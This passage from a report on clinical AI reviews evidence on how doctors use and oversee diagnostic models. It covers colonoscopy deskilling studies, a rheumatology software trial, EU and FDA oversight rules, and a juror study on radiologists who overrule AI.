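Checking the model alone would therefore miss this problem. In the NHS study, researchers compared Google's model with the first human reader by age, ethnicity and deprivation, and found no systematic disparities. This result is reassuring about the model, but no radiologist used its output, so the comparison cannot show how a team would perform.

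The NHS study also shows how hard it is to assess small groups. Its older data covered 115,973 women, but only 1,132 were of mixed ethnicity, and roughly 20 of those would have had cancer. The model's sensitivity for them was 4.8 points lower than the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. A single hospital would have far fewer such patients, so programmes would have to pool their records of the doctor's initial opinion, the model's suggestion and the doctor's decision.

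### Do doctors lose their skill?

Doctors who rely on a model may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. These doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced a model that marks suspected growths on the screen. They then used it on some days but not others as part of a trial.

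Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly three months before the model arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without the model. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were slightly younger. After adjustment for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

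The growths that endoscopists stopped finding were probably mostly less dangerous. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and endoscopists found six cancers in the earlier period and eight in the later one.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the model, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned about such factors in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Workload is an obvious candidate, because a busier endoscopist may look less carefully. The researchers counted 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without the model, in the later period and 795 in the earlier one, even though they left out the first 100 at each centre after the model arrived. In their published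 reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

Three months also seems too short to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for an average of 28 years. A change in attention is more plausible. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who responded to the study, cite eye-tracking research in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the screen when a model was marking it. They suggest that endoscopists start to look for the marks instead of the growths. If that habit carries over to days without the model, detection would fall, but it should recover after the model is withdrawn.

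A later Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had a model, while they used one, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

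| | Before | With the model | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group had changed significantly by the end. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the model on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work.

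However, the Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss of skill. For the experienced group, it is compatible with a fall of up to about five points. The inexperienced endoscopists had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed the kind of loss that the Polish data suggest.

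The little evidence available suggests that training with AI does not stop trainees from acquiring the skill, though some worry that it may. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists trained with a model did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But they compared only six endoscopists, using past records.

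The usual remedy is regular practice with the model switched off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, and also want hospitals to measure performance with and without the model separately. The measurement is clearly useful, but practice alone may not be enough. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their later colonoscopies without the model, far more than any hospital would schedule as practice, and their detection rate still fell.

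### Skills that medicine may no longer need

Losing a skill matters less if nobody needs it. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, he says, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly prefer the term "skill reallocation". If the model reliably spots polyps, the endoscopist can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel surface and deciding what to do about each polyp.

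Whether the model's benefit outweighs the loss of unaided skill depends partly on how often doctors have to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which models raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If using the model also lowers unaided detection by 6.0 points, as in Poland, overall detection improves as long as endoscopists work without the model in fewer than 57% of colonoscopies.

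But the 8.1 points may be an overestimate. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the same endoscopists often work both with and without the model in such trials, so the comparison group may already have lost some skill. If its detection rate had already fallen by the full 6.0 points, the model's gain over the original rate would be only 2.1 points, and the break-even share would be 26%. Even that is well above the share of colonoscopies that a hospital would normally do without a working model. On detection alone, a loss of unaided skill is therefore a poor reason to remove a model that works.

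Loss of diagnostic skill is a reason for concern about oversight, because doctors need that skill to judge whether a model's answer is right. An endoscopist who has stopped searching for growths herself will find fewer of the ones the model misses. By contrast, surgeons had less need to open the abdomen because keyhole surgery improved.

### Benefits in routine care

The colonoscopy studies also show that a benefit can shrink outside controlled trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which a model raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the Norwegian trial, held in ordinary outpatient clinics, only the inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with a model. The two trials used different measures, but Pedersen and colleagues cite other studies of everyday practice that also found no benefit for experienced endoscopists.

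Regulatory approval does not guarantee more accurate diagnoses. Prof. Valmed, a language model for doctors, received the European CE mark in March 2025, which allows its sale for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomised trial in which Knitza and colleagues asked 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease, with or without the software. Only about a quarter were rheumatologists.

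| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Right diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | |

The software more than halved the time per case but did not make the first diagnosis more accurate. The ten-point difference in top-three accuracy could be due to chance. The trial used only three cases, all uncommon diseases, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform on the patients a general physician usually sees.

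The physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Before using the software, those in the Prof. Valmed group were right in 22% of cases, with an average confidence of 39%. With it, they were right in 33%, with an average confidence of 57%. The other group did just as well with its usual resources, so the rise in accuracy cannot be attributed to the software. Only 36% of the software's users said that mistakes were easy to fix, which suggests that they had little practical control over it.

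Saving two minutes per case is still valuable if accuracy is no worse, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss of accuracy. In practice, other work may also take up some of the time saved. Strong and colleagues, in their review of 140 studies, describe "hidden work" that measures of speed tend to leave out, such as checking outputs, dealing with false alarms, recording reasons and explaining the software to patients.

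The same review found little evidence about effects on patients. About 86% of the studies reported positive results, but mostly for short-term measures such as accuracy, time or user acceptance. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four measured patients' clinical outcomes in real care. Strong and colleagues call for longer studies, set in working hospitals, that follow patients after the decision and record harms as well as benefits.

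### What oversight laws require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats most diagnostic software as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
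- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Hospitals must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest.

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on whether doctors can check it. Under a 2016 law, such software can be exempt if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Strong and colleagues note that one of the FDA's principles for medical devices that use machine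 learning concerns the performance of the human-AI team.

Both approaches assume that a doctor who can check an answer will often catch the errors. Evidence on error detection gives this assumption limited support. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, flawed advice lowered the scores of physicians trained to judge it. One planted error was a muscle test that was not in the case, which they could have caught by rereading the page. The American condition concerns whether a doctor can review the reasons and doesn't address whether she does so when patients are waiting.

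A doctor can reasonably be expected to catch some errors, such as an answer based on the wrong patient's record, a finding plainly absent from the image, or a diagnosis that the patient's history rules out. But she cannot be expected to notice a gradual fall in accuracy. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, most participants did not notice even when the model went from nearly always right to always wrong, and real failures are usually smaller and develop more gradually.

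A doctor can therefore meet the Article 14 duty to notice malfunctions only with help. The hospital has the pooled records that can reveal a failing model, and the developer knows when an update has changed the scores. If the hospital gives her an override button but none of this information, she cannot carry out the duty.

### How jurors judge an override

When a patient sues, a jury may have to decide whether the doctor used the model properly. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge fictional lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

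| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Participants were significantly harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct model than on one who had worked without AI. They were not significantly more lenient when the model had made the same mistake as the radiologist. Participants read short descriptions online and, unlike jurors, did not hear expert witnesses or discuss the case, so the results do not predict real verdicts.

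Still, the result suggests an incentive against independent judgment. A radiologist who overrules a false alarm spares a healthy patient a biopsy and faces no lawsuit, but if she overrules a true one, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the model's mark on the tumour. Deferring to every alarm would therefore be legally safer for her, even when most alarms are false. Participants tended to be more lenient when told the model's error rates, which suggests that some of their harshness came from not knowing how often such alarms are wrong.

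The existing literature mostly holds the doctor responsible. Strong and colleagues found 13 papers that take this position and two that describe a growing mismatch between influence and responsibility, because developers and hospitals increasingly shape decisions for which only the doctor is held responsible. They conclude that making clinicians responsible does not by itself prevent predictable failures. A fairer division would hold the doctor responsible for what she could have seen in the individual case, the hospital for monitoring and training, and the developer for errors that an update introduced.

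Such a division would require records that few hospitals are likely to have. Only six of the 140 studies proposed documenting when and how AI had influenced a decision. If a hospital stored the radiologist's first opinion, the model's answer and version, and the final decision for every patient, a court judging one wrong override could also see how many of her other overrides were right and whether the hospital had known that the model was failing.
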